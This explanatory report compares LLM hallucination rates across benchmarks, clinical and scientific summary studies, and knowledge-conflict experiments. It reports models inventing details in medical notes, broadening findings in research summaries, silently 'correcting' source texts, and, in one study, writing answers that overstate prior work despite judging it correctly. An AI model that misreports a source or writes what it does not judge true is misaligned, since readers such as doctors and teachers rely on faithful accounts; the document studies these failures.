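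### Short answers from retrieved material, and questions about images

The suite's Search test helps separate the effect of the material from the effect of a long answer. The model can search the web, and the results go into its context, but the grader only compares a short answer with a reference. Some questions require combining several facts, such as finding the sum of the birth years of three boxers who competed at the Olympics in the 1960s.

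All 15 models gave fewer wrong answers on this test than on the direct questions, and their rates of wrong answers were also below their Grounding failure rates.

| | Wrong answers, Search | Wrong answers, Parametric | Failures, Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.8% | 22.2% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | 13.2% | 30.9% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7% | 44.7% | 54.4% |

This suggests that the high Grounding failure rates have more to do with long answers and strict marking than with the presence of documents. It isn't proof, because the questions differ and a model that searches can look again if the first page doesn't help. A model given a contract by a user has only that text, whether or not it contains the answer.

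In the Multimodal test, the supplied material is an image. A judge checks whether the model's answer contradicts the image, common knowledge, or a list of facts that people wrote for each question. One model's description of a mural of the alphabet covered every essential fact, but placed the artist's name in white text inside the painting, when it is in black text below the painting.

For 10 of the 15 models, the share of answers with a contradiction was higher than the share of wrong direct answers. Gemini 3 Pro's figures were 42.7% and 22.2%. However, many of the questions also depend on stored knowledge. One asks what year a pictured Mexican locomotive was introduced, which can't be determined from the picture. The test therefore counts misread images and misremembered facts together, so its results can't show which is more common.

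### Knowledge and grounding as separate skills

The suite gives better evidence on whether models that do well on direct questions also do well with documents, and the link is weak. If the 15 models are ranked by accuracy on each test, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.28, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. With so few models, that could easily be chance. The reasoning model o3 came fourth on direct questions but second to last on Grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash came ninth on direct questions and second on Grounding.

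A model can improve on direct questions without improving on supplied material. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a 35% lower error rate on the Parametric test than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's Grounding accuracy was about five points lower, at 69.0% against 74.2%. The two tests still had different leaders the following March, when The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed GPT-5.2 first for Grounding, with 76.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first for Parametric, with 78.9%.

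A buyer who picks a model because it answers factual questions accurately may therefore get a mediocre summariser, whose summaries depart from the source. The weak relationship between accuracy on the two tasks also makes it less likely that fabrication is a single trait that varies in degree from model to model.

### Comparisons that do not rely on the same judges

*AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), a smaller study in Arabic, gave 12 models 300 questions with no accompanying text and 100 articles to summarise. The models ranged from small Arabic ones to GPT-4o, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. Two native speakers checked each output for several types of error, and a third settled disagreements. The study averaged the results into one score per model for each task. A score can exceed 1 because an output can contain more than one type of error.

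Eight of the 12 models had a lower (better) score on summaries than on questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.235 to 0.105, and o3's from 0.255 to 0.145. The four that did worse on summaries were Fanar, Gemma, Bloom and QwQ. Fanar's score more than doubled, from 0.508 to 1.172.

The scores aren't strictly comparable, because each task had its own list of possible errors, and the lists included faults that aren't fabrications, such as vague answers and words in the wrong language. QwQ made fewer factual errors in its summaries than in its answers. Its overall error score was higher for summaries mainly because it repeatedly switched out of Arabic, strayed from the articles and ignored instructions.

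Two kinds of error appear on both lists and clearly count as fabrications. These are wrong names and wrong values, such as dates and ages. Adding the two together gives a fairer comparison:

| Name and value errors per 100 outputs | Direct questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.7 | 7.0 |
| Allam | 32.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.0 | 15.0 |
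| Jais | 24.0 | 28.0 |
| Fanar | 34.7 | 52.0 |

On this measure, 10 of the 12 models did better on summaries. Jais and Fanar were the exceptions. With the article in its context, a model can copy a name or a date that it would otherwise have to recall.

A summary can get every name right and still misreport what the people did. The annotators also found that 10% of GPT-4o's summaries and 37% of Llama's contradicted or departed from the article.

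Alansari and Luqman also measured what share of the facts in each summary was wrong, which is close to an error rate per claim. It averaged 2.1% for GPT-4o, 3.2% for o3 and 6.6% for Allam, though at least one in 10 of GPT-4o's summaries contained an error. The low shares of wrong facts support the estimate that capable models make fewer errors per claim with documents, at least on short articles. But more than half of the facts in the summaries by Bloom, an older open model, were wrong.

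According to the paper's abstract, factual errors outnumber faithfulness errors "across all models and tasks". This compares types of error within each task, so it doesn't show that models err less on supplied documents than on direct questions. The study's own results also contradict it on summaries, where faithfulness errors outnumber factual errors for eight of the 12 models. The name and value errors are better evidence, though 100 articles per model is a small sample and most of the models are small by current standards.

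A larger comparison, in Chinese, also found that most models were better at staying consistent with supplied material than with reality. *Beware AI's Tall Tales* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 Chinese and American models, including 15 reasoning models. It scored them separately on how well they avoided contradicting reality and how well they avoided departing from the context.

This agrees with the Arabic results, but it is weaker evidence about synthesis than it may seem. IDM's *Leading AI Models Fail Accuracy Tests* (2025) describes tests of how models retrieve information, identify misinformation and handle prompts that contain contradictions. A model can respond well to a contradictory prompt and still add unsupported claims to a summary of a long report. The study ranks how well models control each kind of error, so a higher score on one scale than on the other does not establish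 a lower underlying error rate.

### The models of late 2026

Most of those models are at least a year old. For newer ones, the best available comparison is between Artificial Analysis's direct questions and Vectara's summaries. A site that collects benchmark results lists scores on both for three current models. In this table, the direct-question scores are converted to wrong answers per 100 questions asked.

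| | Wrong answers per 100 direct questions | Failed summaries per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | about 19 | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 17 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 2 | 12.1 |

The testers' own publications support part of this. Artificial Analysis lists a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. That is a share of the questions the model did not get right, so it gave wrong answers to at most four questions in 100. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra's rate at 51% on the previous version of the test, which fits a figure of 19 wrong answers per 100 questions if the model answers about 63% correctly. The summary figures come only from the site that collected them, so small differences between them mean little.

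Astra and Opus gave roughly twice as many wrong answers as failed summaries, while Argon produced about six times as many failed summaries as wrong answers. Argon's low number of wrong answers mostly reflects how often it declines. If two wrong answers per 100 questions amount to 4% of the questions it did not get right, then it answered about half the test correctly and declined nearly all the rest. Declining doesn't help much with summaries, because the model has the article and can nearly always write something about it. Any errors are scattered through an otherwise sound text, so declining the whole task would be a poor way to avoid them.

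How readily a model guesses can also change quickly from one release to the next. Astra's 51% is down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis found that accuracy did not fall. At equal accuracy, a drop of that size removes almost half of the wrong answers. A developer could therefore reverse whether a model errs more on direct questions or on documents by training it to abstain more on direct questions, without changing how it handles documents.

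Even Argon's result may not hold if errors are counted by claim. If each of its summaries contains 20 claims, the failed summaries would need to average more than three unsupported claims for the error rate per claim to reach 2%. A confusing article could produce that many, but if most failed summaries contain only one unsupported claim, the rate is about 0.6%.

As models learn more, they may no longer err more often on direct questions than on supplied material. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 12 of every 100 questions wrong on Artificial Analysis's test, which is already close to the share of summaries that the three models in the table get wrong.

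### What a controlled comparison would need

None of these studies shows that adding a document makes a model fabricate more. On the FACTS tests, models fail on long grounded answers about as often as they get hard direct questions wrong, but the long answers make many more claims. The error rate per claim is usually lower with supplied material, although people who check only whether a response contains an error may reasonably conclude that supplied material is no safer.

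Isolating the effect of the material would require asking a model the same questions with and without a document. Existing tests rarely do this, even when they cover both cases. The *LLM Hallucination Detection Leaderboard*, for example, uses one set of questions with supporting text and an unrelated set of about 11,000 prompts without any. The closest comparison in the FACTS suite uses one group of its search questions, of which Gemini models of the time answered 30% correctly without search and 38% with it. Those figures don't show whether the remaining responses were wrong answers or abstentions.

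The length of the answer has to vary separately from the material, which requires four versions of each question:

| | No document | Document containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Short answer** | Recall one fact | Locate one fact |
| **Several paragraphs** | Write about the subject from memory | Write about the subject from the document |

Comparing across a row would show the effect of the document, and comparing down a column would show the effect of writing more. The FACTS comparison is between the top left and bottom right cells, which differ in both respects, so it can't separate the two effects. Adding a version with a document that is on the right subject but lacks the answer would test whether the model detects that the answer is missing.

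The marking needs to be the same in every cell. Annotators would check each claim against the world, and claims in the right-hand column against the document as well, so that a true addition doesn't count as an error only when a document is present. Researchers should report abstentions separately and choose questions from those people actually ask, without first discarding the ones models get right. If a judge model does the marking, a sample of human ratings from each cell would show whether the model marks long answers more harshly than short ones.

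Such an experiment would need about 3,200 questions in each cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, or somewhat fewer if researchers compare the two responses to each question directly. AraHalluEval had 300 questions and 100 articles.

Even a perfect comparison between supplied material and direct questions would cover only facts that a model could know without the document. A model can't recall last quarter's Halden kettle sales, for example, because the figures exist only in the company's memos. For private material like this, the useful comparison is between tasks on the same documents, such as finding a figure in one memo and explaining why two memos disagree.

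## What error rates do experts find in medical and scientific summaries?

Leaderboards mostly use judge models to find fabrications. In medicine and science, specialists have also checked model-written summaries by hand against the original consultation, hospital note or journal article. Their results vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

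The errors fall into four kinds. An invention adds information missing from the source, and a distortion misreports what the source says. An overgeneralisation applies a finding to people or conditions beyond those the source describes. An omission leaves out something the reader needed. Omissions are not fabrications, but leaving out a qualification can turn a sound finding into an overgeneralisation.

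### Two clinical studies of GPT-4

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write clinical notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations. They repeated this under 18 set-ups with different prompts and processing steps, which produced 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences. For each note, two doctors from a pool of 50 checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found that 191 sentences (1.47%) were unsupported. Asgari and colleagues all list an affiliation with Tortus AI, a London company whose product supplied the baseline prompts.

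Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, measured how many summaries contained errors. They gave GPT-4 the doctor's notes from 100 random visits to a San Francisco emergency department and had it turn each note, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary of about 235 words. Two resident doctors in emergency medicine checked each summary. They found a hallucination in 42% of the summaries, a relevant omission in 47% and an inaccuracy in 10%. Only 33% had no errors. The older GPT-3.5 did worse, with hallucinations in 64% of its summaries and no errors in 10%.

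Both studies used versions of GPT-4 from June 2023, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. Williams and colleagues told the model not to add anything that wasn't in the note, and Asgari and colleagues gave the same instruction in capital letters in several of their prompts.

Most of the 29-fold gap between the published rates of 1.47% and 42% arises because the first is measured per sentence and the second per summary. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. At 1.47% per sentence, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one fabrication, according to the formula that links claim rates to summary rates. The estimate falls to about 31% if the worst set-up, which produced 54 of the 191 fabrications in 25 notes, is treated separately.

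The two studies are easier to compare as errors per 100 documents. In the table, distortions include the negations, wrong contexts and wrong causes that Asgari and colleagues counted, and the inaccuracies that Williams and colleagues counted.

| Errors per 100 documents | Asgari and colleagues | Williams and colleagues (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 18 | 48 |
| Distortions | 24 | 10 |
| All fabrications | 42 | 58 |
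| Omissions | 380 | 64 |

The remaining difference in fabrications is partly due to how the notes were prepared. The hospital had removed identifying details before the test, and in 15 cases GPT-4 filled a blank with something plausible, such as "headache". A hospital using the tool on its own records would not have those blanks. Without these cases, Williams and colleagues' count drops to 43 per 100 summaries, almost the same as the 42 in the other study. The match is partly luck, because the source texts and set-ups differed so much.

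The ranking reverses for omissions, with the study that reported the low 1.47% rate recording about six times as many per document as the other study. Its doctors checked each transcript sentence by sentence and marked clinically relevant content missing from the note, whereas the residents in the other study listed what they thought a discharge summary should have included. A long conversation also contains more that can be left out than a doctor's note does.

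The number of fabrications depended heavily on the set-up. With the same model and the same 25 consultations, one of Asgari and colleagues' later set-ups produced three fabrications, and the worst produced 54. The 1.47% figure is therefore an average over good and bad ways of using GPT-4, including a test that started from a deliberately flawed note.

### Where the errors fall and how serious they are

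In both studies, fabrications were most common in the plan, which sets out what the patient and other doctors should do next. Of the 48 fabrications that Williams and colleagues recorded, 27 concerned what should happen after the visit. One summary listed follow-up with rheumatology and neurology, which the original note never mentioned. Others added standard warnings about when to return to hospital. Much of this advice was medically appropriate, but the doctor had not recorded giving it. When the researchers excluded the invented follow-up advice and the filled-in blanks, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

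Distortions are harder to spot because the topic is in the source. One summary reported a positive result for an eye-movement test used in dizzy patients when the result was negative. Asgari and colleagues found 56 such reversals, mostly in the plan. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, a summary named the right diabetes drug and correctly reported that the dose had increased, but attributed the increase to "worsening control". The doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the repeat blood test had not yet been done.

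In the emergency summaries, GPT-4's omissions were most common in the physical examination, where it left out findings such as a heart murmur or a cut, and in the history of the complaint. A doctor who checks only the plan would miss most of these omissions.

The two studies differ on which errors matter most. Asgari and colleagues classed 44% of the fabrications as "major", meaning they could change the diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 17% of the omissions. In the emergency study, one senior doctor scored every GPT-4 error for potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average was 0.57 overall, 0.42 for hallucinations, 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies.

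Different definitions probably account for much of the disagreement. Williams and colleagues counted a lot of harmless routine advice as hallucinations, and counted contradictions separately, as inaccuracies. Asgari and colleagues included contradictions among fabrications and considered them the most worrying type. An error can also change a patient's treatment without doing much harm.

A low average severity score can hide dangerous errors. The highest score in the emergency study, a 6, went to a summary in which GPT-4 filled a blank with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Two omissions scored 4, including a failure to mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency response for stroke. Few researchers measure severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

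### Tools built into hospital records

Hospitals now use such tools on real patients, whose records contain far more than one note. In a 2026 preprint, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated 706 summaries from a system of seven hospitals, produced by a tool from Epic, which sells hospital record software. The researchers split 671 summaries into 40,452 small units of content, and an automated detector flagged 11.79% of the units. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports this figure as a share of units, although its headline suggests that about one summary in eight was faulty.

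The detector flagged 11.79% of units, which is much worse than flagging 12% of summaries. Each summary had about 60 units, so it flagged an average of seven per summary. Counting units instead of sentences doesn't explain why this rate is higher than Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%. A sentence usually contains more than one unit, so counting by sentence would probably raise the 11.79%.

This figure comes from the detector, not from experts marking errors. Physicians checked the detector on only five summaries and agreed with it on 97% of the 295 units in them, which leaves about nine disagreements. If all nine were false alarms and the detector raised them at the same rate throughout, the true rate would still be close to 9%. But five summaries are too few to establish how the detector performs on the other 671.

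The tool also drew on an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. This leaves a lot of room for omissions, although hospital notes repeat one another, so the tool didn't necessarily miss 94% of the relevant information. When the researchers compared 385 pairs of regenerated summaries, only 38% had the same meaning. A doctor who has checked one version therefore can't assume that the next will be correct.

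Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a small pilot of a different tool, in which doctors reported that the summaries were safe and errors were rare. TechTarget reports that the tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and that 11 hospital doctors used it for ten weeks. They could edit or ignore the drafts, and the safety results come from their feedback. Such feedback covers only the errors that a busy doctor notices, so it will tend to give a lower error rate than a sentence-by-sentence check. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors rated 75 of 208 summaries negatively, but their complaints included length and repetition as well as false information.

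### Comparison with human writers

People make these mistakes too. In the study with the simulated records, clinicians identified 11 errors in AI summaries and 12 in those written by other clinicians, across 70 patients. But in a trial of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York, senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in summaries that began as AI drafts than in those junior doctors had written themselves, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. The junior doctors had already edited the AI drafts.

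Asgari and colleagues say that their best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers, who averaged one error and four omissions per note in earlier research. But they compare only the set-ups' major omissions with all of the human ones. With minor omissions included, their two best set-ups left out about 3.4 and 2.2 items per note, which is still fewer than four but by a much smaller margin.

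Human error rates can also be overstated. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a hallucination rate of 9.6% for scientific summaries written by models and 40.6% for plain-language summaries written by people, both on cancer research. However, models marked the summaries, and the two sets came from different collections. The models may also have penalised the human writers for adding background for lay readers.

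### Findings that grow in the summary

Summaries of research can go wrong without a single invented fact. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, which produced 4,900 summaries. Two specialists in text analysis and science communication marked whether each text contained a broad conclusion. They looked for three changes:

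- from a claim about a specific group or quantity to one about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- from the past tense to the present
- from a description of results to a recommendation

A third researcher, who did not know which texts came from models, marked 100 of them and largely agreed with the others.

Twenty of the 100 medical abstracts already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the other 80 added one, first with a simple request and then with a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies. The percentages are calculated from counts by Peters and Chin-Yee, who tested two of the models only with the simple request.

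| | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 8 (10%) |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse and nearly doubled the overall odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make models more likely to produce them, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this explanation.

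They also compared several models' summaries with those written by experts for *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarises medical research for doctors. The human summaries of the 100 articles were not significantly more likely than the articles themselves to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities. If 40% of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, 76% of the models' summaries would, which is less than twice as many.

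These rates count changes of very different importance. One abstract stated that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with a lower incidence of certain cancers in adults with obesity, and DeepSeek changed this to "is associated". Few readers would call that a fabrication. Another abstract described a procedure on leg veins as safe and possible to perform successfully, but the summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option", a claim a doctor could reasonably act on. Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified or how much harm they could do, so their figures are better read as rates of altered scope than of false statements.

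The paper also warns that newer models tended to overgeneralise more, but the trend was uneven. With a simple request, the number of medical texts with a broad conclusion rose by 14 when GPT-3.5 summarised them, by 30 with GPT-4 Turbo and by 45 with ChatGPT-4o, but by only 21 with ChatGPT-4.5.

### Evidence on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the summary test on 2026 models. The closest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), asked people and models to rate scientific conclusions. The models rated "generics", unqualified statements about a whole category, higher than laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the human participants clearly disliked them. A model that rates such statements as more credible might well write more of them, but the experiment did not measure that.

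Specialists who have checked the output of newer models have found few fabrications. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), leading models extracted evidence from papers on microbes and cancer with minimal hallucinations. Omissions were frequent but mostly minor. The models were worse at criticising methods and noticing when a paper contradicted itself, which both require more than locating a passage. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared summaries of a medical consensus statement by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with experts' summaries. Each model wrote only one summary per prompt and section of the document, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in quality.

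Overstatement persists in the newest models. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested whether models could tell that earlier work had not answered 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. GPT-6 Astra judged 98% of the questions correctly but plainly described them as unstudied in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The models made the questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their written answers.

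The 8% doesn't imply a 92% fabrication rate, because an answer that doesn't call a question unstudied isn't necessarily false. But a lack of ability can't explain the overstatements, because the models detected most of them in a separate check against the papers' full texts.

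## Why does stored knowledge displace what the document says?

When GPT-4 filled a blank in a hospital note with "headache", it did not take the word from the note. Stored knowledge influences every word a model writes, including words it should take from the document. Researchers can measure this influence most easily in a knowledge conflict, where the document contradicts what the model learned in training.

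### Two sources for one date

Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article that wrongly dates the Apollo 11 Moon landing to July 1971 instead of July 1969. The model has written "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July" and must now choose the next token. Some attention heads fetch "1971" from the article and raise its score. The feed-forward layers, shaped by a great many texts about the landing, raise the score of "1969". Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, write the final score of a token w as a sum of such contributions. In simplified form it is

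score(w) = A(w) + F(w) + S(w)

where A(w) is the total from all the attention heads, F(w) is the total from all the feed-forward layers, and S(w) is what the latest token contributes before any layer has processed it. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(1969) / P(1971) = e^(score(1969) − score(1971))

If "1969" scores 7 and "1971" scores 6, the model has a 73% chance of choosing the familiar year, assuming no other token is likely. If the article repeats its date and this adds two points to "1971", the chance of "1969" falls to 27%. These scores are made up, and in a real model the contributions from memory and the article also mix, because each layer works on what earlier layers have added. The final score doesn't show where the points came from, so a remembered date reads just like a copied one.

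In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked GPT-4o what year Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a committee of the US House of Representatives, and changed the year in the accompanying document. The correct year is 1976.

| Year in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|
| No document | 1975 |
| 1899 | 1975 |
| 1965 | 1965 |
| 1976 | 1976 |
| 1987 | 1977 |
| 2053 | 1975 |

GPT-4o repeated the document's false date when it was 1965, but not when it was 1899 or 2053. When the document's date was 1987, the model answered 1977, which matched neither the document nor its own earlier answer. Its stored answer was also wrong by a year, so replacing the document's date did not make the answer correct.

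### How often the document loses

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, ran an early version of this test. They took questions that came with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, and the question asked whom it fought in the First World War. The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

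M = o / (o + s)

where o is the number of responses that gave the original answer and s is the number that gave the substitute.

The models were versions of T5, an older Google model, trained further to answer questions from passages. They reverted to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions and up to 75% after training on another. On questions like those in the training set, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

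The conflict also produced answers that came from neither the document nor the model's stored knowledge. After "Chile" replaced "The Crazy Chicken" in a passage about the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", one model answered "the oiled bird". In a sample of 40 such responses, almost half contained a made-up answer.

Models learned much of this behaviour in training. For one model, the ratio was 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in the training set, but 1.5% on questions whose answers had not. Models also reverted more often if the passages they trained on had been less relevant, presumably because ignoring the passage had worked during training. Adding altered passages to the training set reduced the 27.1% ratio to 1.9%.

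*ClashEval* tested six general-purpose models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. It included cases where the document was right and the model's stored answer was wrong, as well as the reverse.

| | Document wrong, stored answer right: gave document's answer | Document wrong, stored answer right: gave stored answer | Document right, stored answer wrong: gave stored answer |
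|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 38.8% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 4.1% |

The last column is closest to ordinary use, since most documents that people supply are presumably right about most things. In that column, stored knowledge displaced a correct document only 4% to 7% of the time. In the middle column, Wu and colleagues count the stored answer as a success because it is true. Claude Opus is the best of the six models by that measure, but the worst for someone who wants to know what the document says.

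Newer models give the document's answer far more often, at least in simple tests. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one sentence that stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the wrong answer about 98% to 99% of the time. The first two columns below cover the 150 best-known facts, and the last covers 100 questions of mixed difficulty.

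| Gave the document's wrong answer | Document alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

In the middle column, the model had answered the question earlier in the conversation, without a document. That puts the stored answer into the context, where attention heads can copy it too. A user who asks a question before attaching the document may therefore get a less faithful answer than one who attaches it at the start.

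These results come from a single independent researcher, and a one-sentence document is very different from a report that needs summarising. A question also directs the model to the disputed fact, whereas in a summary that fact is one of many.

### What tips the balance

A model is less likely to give the document's answer when it is more confident in its stored one. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its answer when it had no document. For each rise of ten percentage points in that probability, the model followed the document between 1 and 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. In Jeripity Venkata's test, after Claude had committed to its own answer, it switched to the document's for 95.3% of obscure facts but only 71.7% of famous ones.

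Models also fall back on stored knowledge more often when a document's claim is implausible. GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for a particular use, when the reference answer was 30 mg. It changed its answer to 45 mg when a document gave that figure, but went back to 20 mg when the document gave 300 mg. This tendency therefore protects against absurd errors in a document better than against subtle ones, which a human reader is also more likely to miss. The effect was strongest in the T5 models when a name appeared where a number or date belonged. On familiar questions, they then gave the original answer at least 83% of the time.

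The prompt's wording can outweigh both factors. All five models in Jeripity Venkata's study nearly always gave the document's answer when told to use only the document, however famous the fact. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found that even small changes in wording matter when they repeated a 2023 experiment on 31 open models. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the capital. With a plain question, Qwen3-14B never scored the real capital above the false one. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, the real capital scored higher 95% of the time.

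How the document presents a claim also affects whether the model uses it. All 31 models answered from the document more often when a fluent passage elaborated on the false claim than when the document only stated it, with a median rise of 19 points. Stating the false capital twice raised the share of matching answers to between 85% and 97% in every Pythia model. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues added four related documents to a wrong one, GPT-4o's use of its correct stored answer rose from 36% to 54%.

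Larger models gave stored answers more often, as they had in 2021, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the rate of stored answers. This is partly because small models have less to recall. Several could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflict. Training after the initial stage had no consistent effect. It lowered the rate by about 13 points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by about 21 in one version of Ministral. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, without the chat format that people normally use, so the exact rates may differ in chatbots.

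### Silent corrections

A model summarising a document can replace a false claim with a true one without saying so. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this by planting false names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asking eight models to summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. They chose some false names by a "noise" method, slightly altering the original name's numerical representation and picking the nearest single token. For the "plausible" method, they had GPT-4o supply a name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They counted a silent correction when the output contained the original name and not the false one.

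The published rates for summaries are low, partly because summaries leave out most names. The table's "mentioned" columns give rates recalculated from the published figures, counting only names that appeared in the summary, in either form.

| Silent corrections in summaries | Noise, all names | Noise, mentioned | Plausible, all names | Plausible, mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 41% | 3.5% | 14% |
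| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 25% | 1.9% | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.8% | 13% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models make more silent corrections. That holds within the Llama family for the noise method, and between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o for both methods. But o4-mini, a small reasoning model, had the highest rate, and the Llama models barely differed on plausible names. The noise method may give higher rates because it replaces a full name with a single token, which can make the text obviously odd.

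GPT-4o corrected 11.8% of the noise-altered names in the first quarter of a text and only 1.0% in the last. Most of that gap arises because its summaries mentioned fewer names from the last quarter. Among the names it mentioned, GPT-4o corrected 41% from the first quarter and 21% from the last.

Some corrections may not have come from stored knowledge. When a name occurred several times, the researchers seem to have altered only its first appearance, so the model could have found the original later in the text. In a check on GPT-4o with plausible names, excluding repeated names cut the correction rate for the first quarter from 4.4% to 1.7%, or from 11% to 7% as a share of the names mentioned.

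The question test offered the original and altered names as options. With plausible names, GPT-4.1 chose the altered one, which matched the text, in 64% of cases, compared with 83% for Llama 3.2 3B. But the original was always option A, so a model biased towards the first option would appear to be correcting the text.

Li and colleagues propose three mechanisms:

- **Error correction.** A text calls Kilimanjaro the highest mountain in the world, and the model writes that Everest is, not Kilimanjaro.
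- **Confused references.** The model treats two names for one thing as separate things, such as IBM and International Business Machines, or merges two things that share a name.
- **Conflation.** A text says that Leonardo DiCaprio starred in a film and that Brad Pitt won an award, and the model puts both actors in an award-winning film.

These patterns describe outputs more than causes. They also come from outputs that contain both names, whereas a silent correction contains only the original name. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each pattern appeared, and rated error correction highest in its own summaries with noise-altered names.

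A short instruction to use only the given text roughly halved the rate of silent corrections. GPT-4.1's rate fell from just under 6% to below 2.5% with the noise method. The instruction was less effective than in Jeripity Venkata's test, probably because, unlike a question, a request for a summary doesn't point to the disputed fact.

### Whether a true correction is a fault

In Li and colleagues' opening example, someone asks a model to summarise a student's essay that calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him Chinese corrects the error but misreports the essay. A teacher who read only the summary would give the student credit for a fact the student got wrong.

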